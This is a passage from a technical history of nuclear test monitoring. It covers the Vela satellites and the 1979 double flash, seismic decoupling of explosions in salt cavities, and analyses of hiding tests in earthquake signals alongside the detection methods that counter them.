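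The agreement came quickly compared with the argument over underground tests, perhaps because nobody had to admit inspectors or foreign seismologists. Fisk's panel estimated that the satellite system would cost 234 million dollars to set up and about 120 million a year to run, compared with 1.8 billion and 400 million for the control posts, ships and aircraft. But by March 1961 the United States had not turned the group's recommendations into a formal proposal.

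### The Vela satellites

The United States instead built its own satellites. In April 1959, according to another summary in the ICAAD archive, officials gave the Defense Department overall responsibility for detecting explosions in space. *Satellite Systems*, an official history by the U.S. Space Force, dates the joint satellite programme to a meeting of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA on 15 December 1960. The agencies called the satellites Vela Hotel, later shortened to Vela.

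The first two Vela satellites went up on 16 October 1963, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). This was six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force. *VELA* (1993), a retrospective in *Acta Astronautica*, reports that the programme launched twelve satellites to altitudes of 16 to 17 Earth radii, a little over 100,000 km. All of them far outlasted their design lives, and by 1984 they had recorded data from about 40 events.

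Singer (1965), in *The Vela satellite program for detection of high-altitude nuclear detonations*, describes detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. Using all three makes a nuclear test harder to shield, because a light shield that absorbs X-rays lets most gamma rays and neutrons through. The satellites also monitored natural radiation, which Fisk's panel had named as the main uncertainty.

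Those detectors were designed for explosions in space. From April 1967 new Velas also carried optical sensors, called bhangmeters, pointed at the Earth to detect explosions in the atmosphere. A bhangmeter uses a light-sensitive silicon diode and starts recording when the light is bright enough and rises fast enough. Each of these satellites carried two, one more sensitive than the other. There were many explosions to record, because France and China had not signed the 1963 treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere.

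### Why an explosion in air flashes twice

A bhangmeter can identify a nuclear explosion because the fireball brightens, dims and brightens again. According to Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), the bomb's material reaches about 10 million degrees within a microsecond, and its X-rays heat the surrounding air to about a million. The fireball grows behind a shock front, a thin layer of violently compressed air.

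At first the light increases because the glowing surface grows. The surface also cools, and after a fraction of a millisecond the cooling outweighs the growth, so the light fades. The shock front is opaque during this stage and hides the hotter gas inside. As it expands further, it cools and becomes transparent, and the light from inside escapes. This produces the second peak, which lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 percent of the energy.

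The timing depends on the yield, so analysts can estimate the yield from the time of the minimum and again from the time of the second peak. Agreement between the two estimates is further evidence of a nuclear explosion. Lightning and other natural sources may match a nuclear flash in brightness or timing, but Wright and De Geer argue that they cannot match both.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

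At 00:53 Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, both bhangmeters on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. The light dipped after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, which fits an explosion of about 2 kt. The source was somewhere within an area several thousand kilometres across in the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. It could not be located more precisely because the signal was too weak to trigger a third sensor, which was designed to locate explosions. President Carter wrote in his diary that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

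Nobody could confirm the flash. Two other working Velas did not record it, nor did two missile-warning satellites with bhangmeters that covered part of the same area. All four could have missed the flash because it was outside their view or under cloud. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) recounts that Air Force sampling flights collected no debris, seismic records did not help, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rain proved to be a false alarm.

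Experts nevertheless thought at first that a test was the more likely explanation. A panel sponsored by the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The physicist Richard Garwin wrote in October that he would bet two to one that there had been a test. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, then appointed Garwin, Panofsky and six other scientists to a panel under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT.

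### The Ruina panel's doubts

The panel's main objection came from comparing the two bhangmeters. When both record the same distant light, a given reading on one should always go with the same reading on the other. If the sensitive one reads 20 when the other reads 10, the other should read 10 every time the sensitive one reads 20. The panel plotted the pairs of readings from 12 earlier explosions, and each set fell on a narrow line. The first pulse of the 1979 flash also fell on that line, but the second did not.

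Two sensors 30 cm apart would give different readings if the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck Vela 6911 and knocked off debris, which drifted past the sensors and reflected sunlight into them. The Velas had recorded about a hundred unexplained flashes, known as the "zoo", and the panel thought this was probably another. In May 1980 it concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Panofsky later called this a "Scotch verdict", after the Scottish courts' verdict of "not proven". One member said that the panel had started at odds of four to one in favour of an explosion and ended at four to one against.

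The panel's conclusion suited the White House, because confirming an Israeli test would have meant sanctions against Israel six months after it signed a peace treaty with Egypt in Washington. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash". But a political motive does not make the physics wrong, and the mismatch between the sensors had to be explained.

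### The case for a test

Wright and De Geer looked for that answer in how the satellite worked. A bhangmeter's electronics normally cancel out steady background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but they stop doing so once a flash triggers the sensor. Vela 6911 turned once every 64 seconds, so the background changed during a recording and added to the signal. The two sensors' readings drifted apart for this reason in every confirmed explosion, usually after about 100 milliseconds. The panel had cut off its 12 comparison records where the drift began.

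In 1979 the readings diverged earlier than that. Tests on Vela 6911 after the event showed that the drift could begin after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and in one case after only 2, early enough to distort the second pulse. A memory fault had also erased the second half of every nuclear recording on that satellite from July 1972 to March 1978. The panel therefore had no complete recording of a recent explosion to compare with the 1979 flash, and its report did not mention the fault. The gap also weakens the rival explanation, because nobody can show what Vela 6911 would have recorded from a known explosion in 1979.

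The meteoroid explanation also has problems. Debris could easily reach the sensors' field of view from only 6 of the satellite's 24 solar panels, and most debris from those 6 would fly off in the wrong direction. A 1980 study reproduced both recordings with a single object, but the object had to be a millimetre-wide sphere with a flat facet and a smudge on it, spinning at a particular rate and drifting past at 1 metre per second. The study called this "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason". Nobody has published a working model of the cloud of debris that the expert panel proposed.

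Wright and De Geer also miscalculate how often the zoo would produce such a signal. Of 83 zoo events, 39 were of similar brightness or fainter, and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If the two properties are independent, the chance that an event has both is 0.017, or about one in 60, not the one in 5,000 they give. A zoo of 83 should therefore contain one or two such events. Their comparison of shapes is much stronger, because no published zoo event shows a double flash on both sensors with timings that imply the same yield.

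The first pulse of the 1979 flash rose more slowly than that of a French test in 1974. Several American teams attributed the slower rise to a few tonnes of material around the bomb, which would be consistent with a test on a barge. This fits Carter's mention of a "ship at sea", but the teams' calculations treated the material as air. In another calculation, surrounding a 1 kt bomb with 100 tons of sea water eliminated the first pulse.

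Some evidence does not depend on the satellite. Varona said underwater microphones had picked up sounds typical of a nuclear explosion at sea. The US Naval Research Laboratory traced them to the Prince Edward Islands, South African territory in the southern Indian Ocean. In a companion article, De Geer and Wright (2018) add that the thyroids of some Australian sheep contained iodine-131, a short-lived fission product. The sheep could have grazed under fallout drifting from a test in the southern Indian Ocean. A meteoroid would not easily explain either finding, but the laboratory's report remains secret, and De Geer and Wright reconstructed its contents from letters and other documents.

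Most outside researchers now believe that the flash was a nuclear test, probably an Israeli one, possibly with South African help. Burr and Cohen take that view, as does Leonard Weiss, a former US Senate staff member. Weiss writes in *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018) that nearly all independent observers reject the Ruina panel's conclusion. Israel denies the claim, according to the NZ Herald's *Researchers: Radioactive Australian sheep bolster nuclear weapon test claim against Israel* (2018), and the US government has neither confirmed nor denied a test. A test is the better explanation of the recordings, but the case against Israel is circumstantial. As with the seismic signal from the Kara Sea in 1997, the instruments detected a real event, and the dispute was over its cause.

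The United States now carries bhangmeters and other explosion sensors on its GPS satellites. At least four of these satellites are above the horizon at any point on Earth, so several should detect a flash under a clear sky, whereas only one satellite recorded the 1979 flash. Unexplained flashes continued after Vela. In the 1990s, researchers at Sandia and the US Air Force studied examples from other satellites and reproduced their sharp first spike by firing tiny particles at a bhangmeter's sunshade. That spike looks quite different from the slower first pulse recorded in 1979.

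## Nuclear explosions in cavities, 1964 to 1985

After the 1963 treaty, the possibility of hiding a test in a big hole remained an obstacle to any wider ban, but there were very few nuclear experiments of the kind Killian had wanted. The National Research Council counts three decoupled nuclear explosions: the American STERLING test in 1966, a Soviet test at Azgir in 1976 and the American MILL YARD test in 1985. Only STERLING came close to full decoupling, in which the rock around the cavity stays elastic.

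### Salmon and Sterling

American scientists set off a nuclear explosion in a cavity made by an earlier one. On 22 October 1964 they fired SALMON, a coupled explosion of 5.3 kt, 828 m down in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives the volume of the cavity it left as 19,400 cubic metres, equal to that of a sphere 16.7 m in radius. Rubble and molten salt had collected at the bottom. On 3 December 1966 the scientists exploded STERLING, a 0.38 kt device, inside the cavity.

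SALMON also served as the coupled shot for comparison. It was 14 times as powerful as STERLING, so analysts had to calculate how strong its signal would have been at STERLING's yield of 0.38 kt before they could work out the decoupling factor. The factor was about 72, whereas a computer calculation just before the decoupled test had predicted about 125. In *A case study of the seismic source function*, Denny and Goodman (1990) reanalyzed the data, including records from the five stations that had detected both shots, and confirmed the factor of 72.

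The National Research Council puts the margin of error at 8, while *Seismic Identification Analyses of Cavity Decoupled Nuclear and Chemical Explosions* (Murphy and Barker, 1994) puts it at 20. The paper also describes a check on the decoupling factor. On 17 November 1966 crews had exploded 2.7 tons of chemical explosive, packed tightly in the salt about 350 m from the cavity. If the factor was 70, STERLING's 380 tons should have produced the same signal as a coupled nuclear explosion of 5.4 tons. Chemical explosives give about twice the signal of a nuclear device of the same energy, so the 2.7 tons should have matched STERLING. The two signals were about the same size.

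The two shots did differ in their S-waves. Relative to the first P-waves, the S-waves from the chemical charge were about three times as strong as those from the nuclear one. But Murphy and Barker concluded in 1994 that nobody had a consistently reliable way to tell a decoupled nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

By the Latter criterion, the cavity was slightly too small for STERLING. RAND's formula for the gas pressure gives

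p = 0.2 × 1.59 × 10¹² / 19,400 = 1.6 × 10⁷ newtons per square metre

or about 160 bars. The overburden pressure at that depth was about 180 bars, so the gas reached roughly 0.9 of it, 1.8 times what the criterion allows. Denny and Goodman still found that the cavity behaved much as theory predicted. They concluded that full decoupling in a cavity made by an explosion would raise the factor only slightly above 72.

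### The Azgir test of 1976

The Soviet experiment followed the same plan on a larger scale at Azgir, an area of salt domes north of the Caspian Sea in what is now Kazakhstan. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates the first explosion to 22 December 1971, at a depth of 987 m, and the second to 29 March 1976. The first was a coupled explosion of 64 kt that made a cavity about 74 m across. Soviet scientists then exploded a device of 8 to 10 kt inside that cavity. The first explosion had a body-wave magnitude of 6.06 and the second 4.06.

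These two magnitudes are enough to estimate the decoupling factor D. The 1971 shot shows how strong a coupled explosion is at that spot, and the slope b of the magnitude rule scales it down to the yield Y of the 1976 shot:

log D = (6.06 − 4.06) − b × log(64 / Y)

A slope of 1 means that the signal is proportional to the yield, as RAND's theory assumed. D is then 100 × 8/64 = 12.5 for 8 kt and 100 × 10/64 = 15.6 for 10 kt, which matches the 12 to 15 that the National Research Council reports. The usual slope is 0.75 partly because testers bury larger devices deeper, which does not apply to two shots in the same place.

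Sykes, however, used a slope of 0.787 for Azgir, which gives a factor of about 20 to 23. The 1971 shot was also about 0.2 magnitude units stronger than his formula predicts for 64 kt. Comparing the 1976 shot with the formula instead of with the 1971 shot gives a factor of 13 to 15. All these estimates are far below the 50 to 65 that later computer codes gave for the same test.

Accounts conflict on whether anyone outside the USSR noticed the 1976 test. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that the cavity hid it from seismic observers abroad, but cites no source. The National Research Council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia, and others as far away as Canada, recorded it well, and that, according to news reports at the time, it was promptly identified as a decoupled test. Murphy and Barker also analysed recordings of Azgir cavity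 tests from NORSAR, a seismic array in Norway, and labelled one of the tests decoupled.

The evidence is clearly against Kitov here. He then infers that a tester could hide about 1 kt in a cavity of roughly 20 m radius. He needs other evidence for that, because the 1976 test was much larger, only partly decoupled, and recorded abroad.

Between 1975 and 1979 the Soviet Union also exploded several devices of half a kiloton or less in another Azgir cavity, which was full of water. *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities* (Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, 1996) analyzes the recordings. These explosions do not show how well a state could muffle a test in an air-filled cavity, because water carries the shock to the cavity wall far better than air does.

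### Why an overdriven cavity loses its effect

Every underground explosion has an elastic radius, the distance beyond which the rock behaves elastically. *A Comparative Analysis of the Seismic Characteristics* (Murphy and Barker, 1995) explains decoupling in terms of this distance. For shots at the same depth in the same rock, the strength of the slow waves is proportional to the cube of the elastic radius. Doubling the distance from a bomb cuts the pressure of a strong shock to a quarter in rock but to an eighth in air. Surrounding the bomb with air therefore makes the pressure fall to the elastic limit at a shorter distance, which weakens the signal.

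If the cavity is too small for the yield, the gas stretches and damages the wall, and the elastic radius moves out into the rock. The signal grows with the cube of that radius, so an increase of only about 70 percent cuts the decoupling factor from 72 to about 14.

The National Research Council found that the decoupling factor in salt drops steeply when the gas pressure is between one and two times the overburden pressure. Azgir fell in that range. A sphere 74 m across holds about 212,000 cubic metres, so RAND's formula gives a pressure of about 320 bars for 8 kt and 390 bars for 10 kt. These pressures are about 1.5 and 1.9 times the overburden pressure of about 210 bars, compared with 0.9 times for STERLING.

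The table below compares cavities by their radius scaled to a 1 kt explosion (the radius divided by the cube root of the yield in kilotons). Glenn and Goldstein simulated cavities of a range of sizes in *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt* (1994), and *Differences in seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosives* adds a result for a small cavity.

| Explosion | Radius scaled to 1 kt | Decoupling factor |
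|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Glenn and Goldstein | more than 40 m | near 200 |
| STERLING, measured | 23 m | 72 |
| Simulation, Glenn and Goldstein | about 20 m | about 50 |
| Azgir 1976, measured | 17 to 19 m | 12 to 15 |
| Simulation, *Differences in seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosives* | 10 m | below 3 |

The last row counts against Latter's 1960 claim that a tester could put 20 kt into a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt. With 20 kt in it, such a cavity would have a scaled radius of only 9 to 12 m. Latter had relied on Project Cowboy, where TNT shots at five or six times the overburden pressure were muffled about as well as the Azgir explosion was at less than twice the overburden pressure.

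### Why the computer models expected more

The National Research Council judges that some calculations for salt overestimated full decoupling and that all of them overestimated partial decoupling. The most likely reason is that modellers took the salt's strength from laboratory samples or from salt undisturbed by explosions or mining, while the salt around the STERLING cavity had already been exposed to the SALMON explosion. Denny and Goodman found that STERLING's signal was comparable to the one calculated in an earlier model that assumed slightly weakened salt.

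Later modellers adjusted their codes until they reproduced the decoupling factor of 72 for STERLING, but the same codes then overestimated the factor at Azgir about fourfold. A single test cannot determine all the salt properties that such a model needs. Glenn and Goldstein could also reproduce the Project Cowboy results, but only with a different salt model from the one they used for SALMON, and laboratory and field data supported both models. Damage to the salt near the cavity wall could explain the low factor at Azgir, but it is unclear why the salt there would have been more damaged than the salt in Mississippi.

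J. L. Stevens, John Murphy and other modellers at S-Cubed, a Californian research company, had reasons to expect larger factors. Murphy and Barker report that simulations matching STERLING's results gave factors of 100 to 200 for significantly larger cavities. Nobody has tested such a cavity with a nuclear device, so the data do not rule this out. Project Cowboy's results from mined spheres offer some support. Both nuclear shots in salt took place in cavities that an earlier bomb had damaged, and a carefully mined cavity might muffle a blast better.

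However, by Glenn and Goldstein's figures, a decoupling factor near 200 requires more than five times as much cavity volume per kiloton as STERLING had. Denny and Goodman expected little gain from a larger cavity, at least one made by an explosion. Murphy and Barker themselves used a factor of 70 for full decoupling, to stay consistent with the measurements.

The modellers' case is weaker for overdriven cavities, where the yield exceeds the limit for full decoupling. *Nonlinear finite-difference simulations of cavity-decoupled explosions in salt and tuff*, a report from S-Cubed, found that the signal grows very slowly as the yield rises above this limit, which would let a tester dig much less. Data from Azgir contradict this finding for salt, and the National Research Council notes that Murphy acknowledged the mismatch in 2009.

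In the summer of 1960, Soviet scientists set off 22 chemical charges of 0.1 to 6 tons in a uranium mine in Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan), about 290 m down in hard limestone. Twelve of the charges were in chambers, including three spheres and two elongated rooms. Murphy and colleagues found that a room at least six times as long as it was wide muffled slow waves as well as a sphere of similar volume did, as simulations had predicted. They cautioned that the results depend strongly on how rock responds to low pressures, which was still uncertain.

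Given this uncertainty, a cautious monitor should allow for the larger decoupling factors, because the evidence does not rule them out. A tester, however, has to be sure of the muffling before the shot, and the only cavity test of several kilotons produced a much stronger seismic signal than the codes predicted.

### Mill Yard and weaker rock

MILL YARD took place in 1985 at the Nevada Test Site, in a hemispherical cavity 11 m in radius in soft rock. The National Research Council estimates that fully decoupling 1 kt in that rock would take a spherical cavity about 40 m in radius. That is 96 times the volume of MILL YARD's cavity, which at the same depth would fully decouple only about 10 tons. Researchers have not agreed on how much the cavity weakened the signal, so the test adds little to the measurements from salt.

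The S-Cubed simulations of a similar cavity in tuff gave a decoupling factor of about 40 at most. Tuff is less rigid than salt, so the cavity wall moves further for a given gas pressure. A coupled explosion in tuff also gives a weak signal, which leaves less for a cavity to remove. If the shock had not lost energy crushing the pores in the tuff, the factor would have been only about half as large.

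A cavity that is much too small may not muffle the signal at all. Garbin's *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events* looked for partial decoupling in two other American nuclear tests, MISTY ECHO and MINERAL QUARRY. It scaled the signal of MINERAL QUARRY to the yield of MISTY ECHO, compared the two, and found no muffling. Coupling was instead stronger by a factor of 2.

### Why 70 kilotons cannot pass for one

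The National Research Council criticises the claim, based on STERLING's factor, that a tester can make 70 kt look like 1 kt and so escape the monitoring system. STERLING showed only that a 0.38 kt explosion could look like one of about 5 tons. To get the same reduction with 70 kt at the same depth, the tester would need a cavity with 184 times the volume, or about 3.6 million cubic metres. That is a sphere 190 m across, with about 17 times the volume of the cavity that a 64 kt bomb made at Azgir. In a smaller cavity the explosion would be overdriven and the factor would fall.

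The second half of the claim is also wrong, because the International Monitoring System would reliably detect a signal the size of a coupled 1 kt explosion.

Smaller yields pose a more realistic problem. Murphy and Barker estimate that in regions where the rock carries P-waves well, a fully decoupled explosion would have a magnitude of about 2.6 at 1 kt and 3.35 at 10 kt. In earthquake-prone regions, where the rock usually absorbs more of the signal, they estimate 2.2 and 2.95. Mines, quarries and construction sites produce many events of this size. About 7 tons of tightly packed chemical explosive would shake the ground as much as a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion at Azgir.

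### Why muffling is weaker at high frequencies

The factor of 70 applies only to slow vibrations. Seismologists describe a signal by its strength at each frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. For an explosion, the strength is roughly constant up to the corner frequency. Above that, in Murphy and Barker's approximation, the strength falls as the inverse square of the frequency. The corner frequency is inversely proportional to the elastic radius. A decoupled explosion has a smaller elastic radius, so its corner frequency is higher.

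For a 10 kt explosion 1 km deep in salt, the corner frequency, above which the signal falls off, is about 2 Hz if the shot is coupled and 12.5 Hz if it is fully decoupled. Below 2 Hz, both signals are flat and the coupled one is about 70 times stronger. That ratio shrinks between 2 and 12.5 Hz, where only the coupled signal falls with frequency. Above 12.5 Hz, both fall and the ratio changes little.

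The National Research Council puts the decoupling factor at about 15 near 10 Hz, whereas the simple inverse-square rule would give only about 3. A monitor should plan for the higher figure, which means more muffling. For a 1 kt explosion, the factor starts to fall at a higher frequency. The Council puts it at 30 at about 15 Hz and 10 at about 25 Hz.

Corner frequencies also affect the estimate for Azgir. If they scale inversely with the cube root of the yield, the coupled 64 kt shot of 1971 had a corner frequency of about 1 Hz, close to the frequencies that distant stations record best. Its signal at those frequencies may have been somewhat weaker than in proportion to its yield, so the true factor for slow waves could be a little above 12 to 15, though still well below the codes' predictions.

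Berkner's panel had suggested a denser network because muffling is weaker at high frequencies. Regional stations often record frequencies up to 20 Hz across most of Russia, near the Chinese and Indian test sites, and throughout North Korea. At a station 32 km from STERLING, the P-waves exceeded the background noise at frequencies up to about 40 Hz.

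## Hiding a test in an earthquake, from the 1960s to the 2020s

A tester without a large cavity could try to cover the signal instead of weakening it. In a scheme American analysts called "hide in earthquake", the tester buries a bomb, waits for a large earthquake and fires while the ground is still shaking. In a related scheme, the tester fires several bombs in quick succession so that their combined waves resemble an earthquake's.

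An earthquake's signal takes several minutes to die away after the first P-waves arrive, and seismologists call this tail the coda. Chouet (1976), in *Source, Scattering and Attenuation Effects on High Frequency Seismic Waves*, explained the coda of small local earthquakes as waves scattered back from irregularities throughout the Earth's crust. If an explosion's P-wave arrives during the coda, a monitor can detect it only if it stands out from these scattered waves.

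By 1971 a witness had described the scheme to the US Congress, and several studies then tried to establish how fast the coda fades. *Short-Period Earthquake Coda Shape as a Function of Geology and System Response*, a mid-1970s report from the contractor Teledyne Geotech, found that the shaking typically falls by 0.7 magnitude units after two minutes, to a fifth of its initial strength, and by about 1.0 after four minutes, to about a tenth. A Swedish study had found a faster fall, but Teledyne thought that study's sample of earthquakes was unrepresentative. The coda is also uneven. After the first minute or two, its quiet stretches are typically 0.3 magnitude units below its peaks, so a monitor might detect an explosion whose signal happened to arrive during one of them.

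Very large earthquakes hide a test better than their magnitude alone would lead one to expect. Sweetser and Cohen (1974), in *Evidence consistent with a multiple‐event mechanism for large earthquakes*, compared 418 smaller earthquakes with 148 of magnitude 7 or above and found that the large ones had stronger codas, even after adjusting for size.

### An experiment with real recordings

In *On Estimating the Effect of Asian Earthquake Codas on the Explosion Detection*, Filson (1973) measured how long an earthquake could hide an explosion from one station, the Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA) in Montana. He took LASA's recording of a presumed Soviet test of magnitude 5.5 in Kazakhstan on 5 September 1968 and scaled it down to imitate ten smaller explosions. He then added a scaled-down copy every 20 seconds to LASA's recordings of about 34 earthquakes in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka,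 on the Pacific coast of the Soviet Union. An automatic detector searched the combined records, and Filson counted the copies it missed.

The number missed, N, grew with the difference between the earthquake's magnitude, mq, and the explosion's, mx:

N = δ × exp[ζ × (mq − mx)]

The explosion stays hidden for N times 20 seconds. For a test in the Kuriles covered by an earthquake there, ζ is 1.20. The value of δ is 4.5 for the codas that hid the most copies and 1.1 for those that hid the fewest. Nobody had tested a bomb in the Kuriles, so Filson had to assume that one would produce the same signal there as in Kazakhstan.

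### How large and how near the earthquake must be

Suppose the tester wants to hide an explosion of magnitude 5.0, which means about 5 kt in the rock of eastern Kazakhstan or 18 kt in Nevada. Two minutes of cover corresponds to six missed copies. The tester cannot know in advance how good the coda will be, so the safe choice for δ is 1.1:

mq − mx = ln(6 / 1.1) / 1.20 = 1.4

The earthquake must therefore have a magnitude of at least 6.4, or at least 7.2 to provide five minutes of cover. With the most favourable codas, a magnitude of 5.2 would be enough for two minutes, but a tester who relied on such codas would often be caught.

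The earthquake also has to be close. If the tester fires before the earthquake's P-waves reach the test site, stations on the far side of the site will record the explosion first. In Filson's example, the earthquake is 50 degrees away, or about 5,600 km, and its P-waves take nine minutes to arrive. If the tester waits for them, a station equally far from both places will record the explosion nine minutes into the coda. The Kuriles are nearly that far from the Kazakh test site. For this pair, δ is 1.9 and ζ is 1.66, so even with the most favourable codas the earthquake would have to be about 1.6 units larger than the explosion. A tester who needed to be sure would want a larger margin.

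The tester has little time to fire, even when the earthquake is nearby. P-waves from an earthquake 300 km away reach the test site after about 40 seconds. If the tester fires at that moment, a station beyond the earthquake records the explosion about 80 seconds into the coda, because the explosion's waves have to travel back past the earthquake. *Seismological evasion* therefore concluded that the explosion must be considerably smaller than the earthquake. The tester would have to make it smaller still in case the coda was weaker than expected or the explosion's signal was stronger.

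### Waiting for the right earthquake

Filson combined his results with a list of the earthquakes recorded from 1963 to 1972. In that decade, Kurile earthquakes provided about 300 two-minute intervals in which LASA might have missed an explosion of magnitude 5.0 in the islands. It would almost certainly have missed the explosion in only about 10 of them. For Kamchatka the figures were about 130 and 5.

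A cautious tester in the Kuriles would thus have had about one opportunity a year. If opportunities come at random, the chance of getting one in the first three months is 22 percent, and the chance of still waiting after a year is 37 percent. The bomb would have to stay in a sealed hole throughout, with its instruments working and a crew ready to fire within two minutes. In that time the crew would have to detect the earthquake, locate it, and judge whether it was large enough. P-waves take about two minutes to cross the Kurile region, so if the earthquake was at the far end, the two minutes could run out before it was safe to fire.

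The monitor would know when to look. Filson estimated that analysts would have to search about 30 intervals a year for a hidden explosion of magnitude 5.0 in the Kuriles, and that in about one of them they could not tell whether a test had taken place. He considered these figures rough because he had used a simple detector at a single station, and he expected a network with better detectors to reduce them.

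Earthquakes large enough to hide a test are common worldwide, but few occur in useful places. Richards and Zavales estimate that about ten a day produce waves similar in size to those of the 1.7 kt RAINIER test. Earthquakes 1.4 magnitude units larger are about 25 times rarer, so one occurs somewhere every two or three days.

A tester could shorten the wait by also muffling the bomb. Murphy and Barker estimated a magnitude of only 2.2 for a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion in an earthquake-prone region. If the same margin of 1.4 units applied, an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 would hide it, and those are about 600 times as common as ones of magnitude 6.4. But the tester would also have to build a large cavity, and still couldn't choose the date of the test.

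### Separating the two signals

An array such as LASA consists of many seismometers spread over a wide area. Analysts can delay and add their recordings to strengthen waves from one direction and weaken waves from others. Filson found that Kurile earthquakes could have hidden a magnitude 5.5 explosion in Kazakhstan from LASA for at most 3.4 hours in the whole decade. For an explosion in the Kuriles, the maximum was about 33 hours, because the array could not separate its waves from earthquake waves arriving from nearly the same direction.

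Stations close to the test site help in that case. The explosion's waves reach them with little loss of strength, while waves from an earthquake a few hundred kilometres away have faded more. They also record high frequencies that distant stations miss.

Filtering out the low frequencies favours the explosion further. A large earthquake has a corner frequency below 1 Hz, so its signal is already falling at 1 Hz. A coupled 10 kt explosion in salt, 1 km deep, keeps its strength up to about 2 Hz. If the earthquake's signal falls as the inverse square of the frequency, moving the filter from 1 to 2 Hz makes the explosion four times as strong relative to the earthquake. For a fully decoupled explosion of the same yield, whose corner frequency is 12.5 Hz, the gain could reach a factor of about 150. Muffling and hiding in a large earthquake therefore work against each other if the monitor has a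 station close enough to record 12.5 Hz. The gain is smaller for the small earthquakes that could hide a muffled test, because their signals also stay strong up to higher frequencies.

### Imitating an earthquake with several bombs

A tester who fires several bombs in sequence accepts that the monitor will detect something and tries to make it look like an earthquake. The main obstacle is that monitors compare surface waves with body waves, and an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake of the same body-wave magnitude. By the early 1970s, American seismologists were studying groups of explosions that produce earthquake-like recordings.

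The spacing of the shots matters because P-waves and surface waves have very different periods. The P-waves that distant stations record complete a cycle in about one second, while the surface waves used for magnitude take about 20 seconds. If two equal bombs explode half a second apart, the upward swing of one P-wave meets the downward swing of the other, and after the first swing they partly cancel. Half a second is only a fortieth of the surface-wave period, so the surface waves add up to almost double the size of those from one bomb.

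The tester could also fire a small bomb first and larger ones several seconds later. Analysts conventionally measure body-wave magnitude in the first few seconds of the P-wave, so the small bomb would determine that magnitude, while all the bombs would contribute to the surface waves.

If surface waves are proportional to yield, the bombs together would need 5 to 10 times the yield of the first one to close the gap that Brune and colleagues found. Imitating a typical earthquake could take much more, because the Aleutian explosion's surface waves were 2.2 magnitude units (a factor of about 160) smaller than those of a matching earthquake.

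The disguise also depends on how the monitor examines the signal. If analysts measure a longer stretch of the P-wave, they find the larger bombs. If they filter the two-bomb signal at 2 Hz, the half-second delay between the bombs is a whole period, so their waves reinforce each other. Bombs placed far apart produce signals whose spacing varies with the direction of the station, so a pattern that looks natural at one station may not at another. Each bomb would still produce an explosion's high ratio of P-waves to S-waves at regional stations.

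A tester might instead let a real earthquake obscure the surface waves. Bungum and Capon (1974) noted that seismologists often detected an event's P-waves but not its surface waves. The missing surface waves could mean that the event was an explosion, but background noise or another event could also have hidden them. In 1976 *Study of seismological evasion. Part III* therefore examined the codas of surface waves as well as P-waves. It used the Soviet Union as its example because the country was so large and geologically varied that every proposed evasion scheme had to be considered.

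### The 2012 review and the Los Alamos experiment

In 2012 the National Research Council said that, apart from tests too small to detect, only two evasion schemes "warrant serious discussion", cavity decoupling and mine masking, in which the tester hides the explosion in a mining blast. The Council had reached the same view in 2002. The difficulties described above are good reasons for omitting earthquakes, since a tester can schedule a mining blast but not an earthquake. The monitoring network had also grown. The IMS had three certified stations of all kinds in October 2000 and 264 by February 2011, so a tester had to hide the explosion from many more stations.

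Detection methods were also improving. Waveform cross-correlation compares incoming signals with a recording, called a template, of an earlier event at the same place. Bobrov, Kitov and Rozhkov (2013), in *Waveform cross correlation for seismic monitoring of underground nuclear explosions*, reported that this method can detect signals two to three times weaker than the CTBTO's standard method can. It works only where a suitable template exists, and recordings of real events mostly come from areas with past earthquakes.

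Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, tested this kind of detector at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They read the Council as concluding that earthquakes cannot effectively mask explosions. Like Filson, they scaled down recordings of real explosions and added them to real seismic data. The explosions took place at the Nevada test site, and the seismic data covered two one-month periods in 2019 at NVAR, an IMS array in the same state.

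According to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025), a detector found a shallow 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time in ordinary background noise. The rate dropped to 37 percent when the explosion's waves overlapped with those of an earthquake within 100 seconds and about 250 km of it. Earthquakes in a swarm can hide one another in the same way, and their detection rate fell from 92 to 16 percent.

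Kitov describes a weakness of cross-correlation that may help explain the drop. The method can find a signal a tenth as strong as the noise if the noise is random, but after a large earthquake the "noise" consists of other seismic signals that resemble the target signal.

The result applies to very small explosions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) sets two conditions for masking: only one array can detect the explosion, and no radioactive material leaks out. A coupled 1 kt nuclear test would produce a signal about 300 times as strong, if the 1.7 tons refers to chemical explosive. Masking it to the same extent would take an earthquake about 2.5 magnitude units larger, which is about 300 times rarer. A 37 percent risk of detection is also high for the tester. Over three such tests, the array would have a 75 percent chance of detecting at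 least one.

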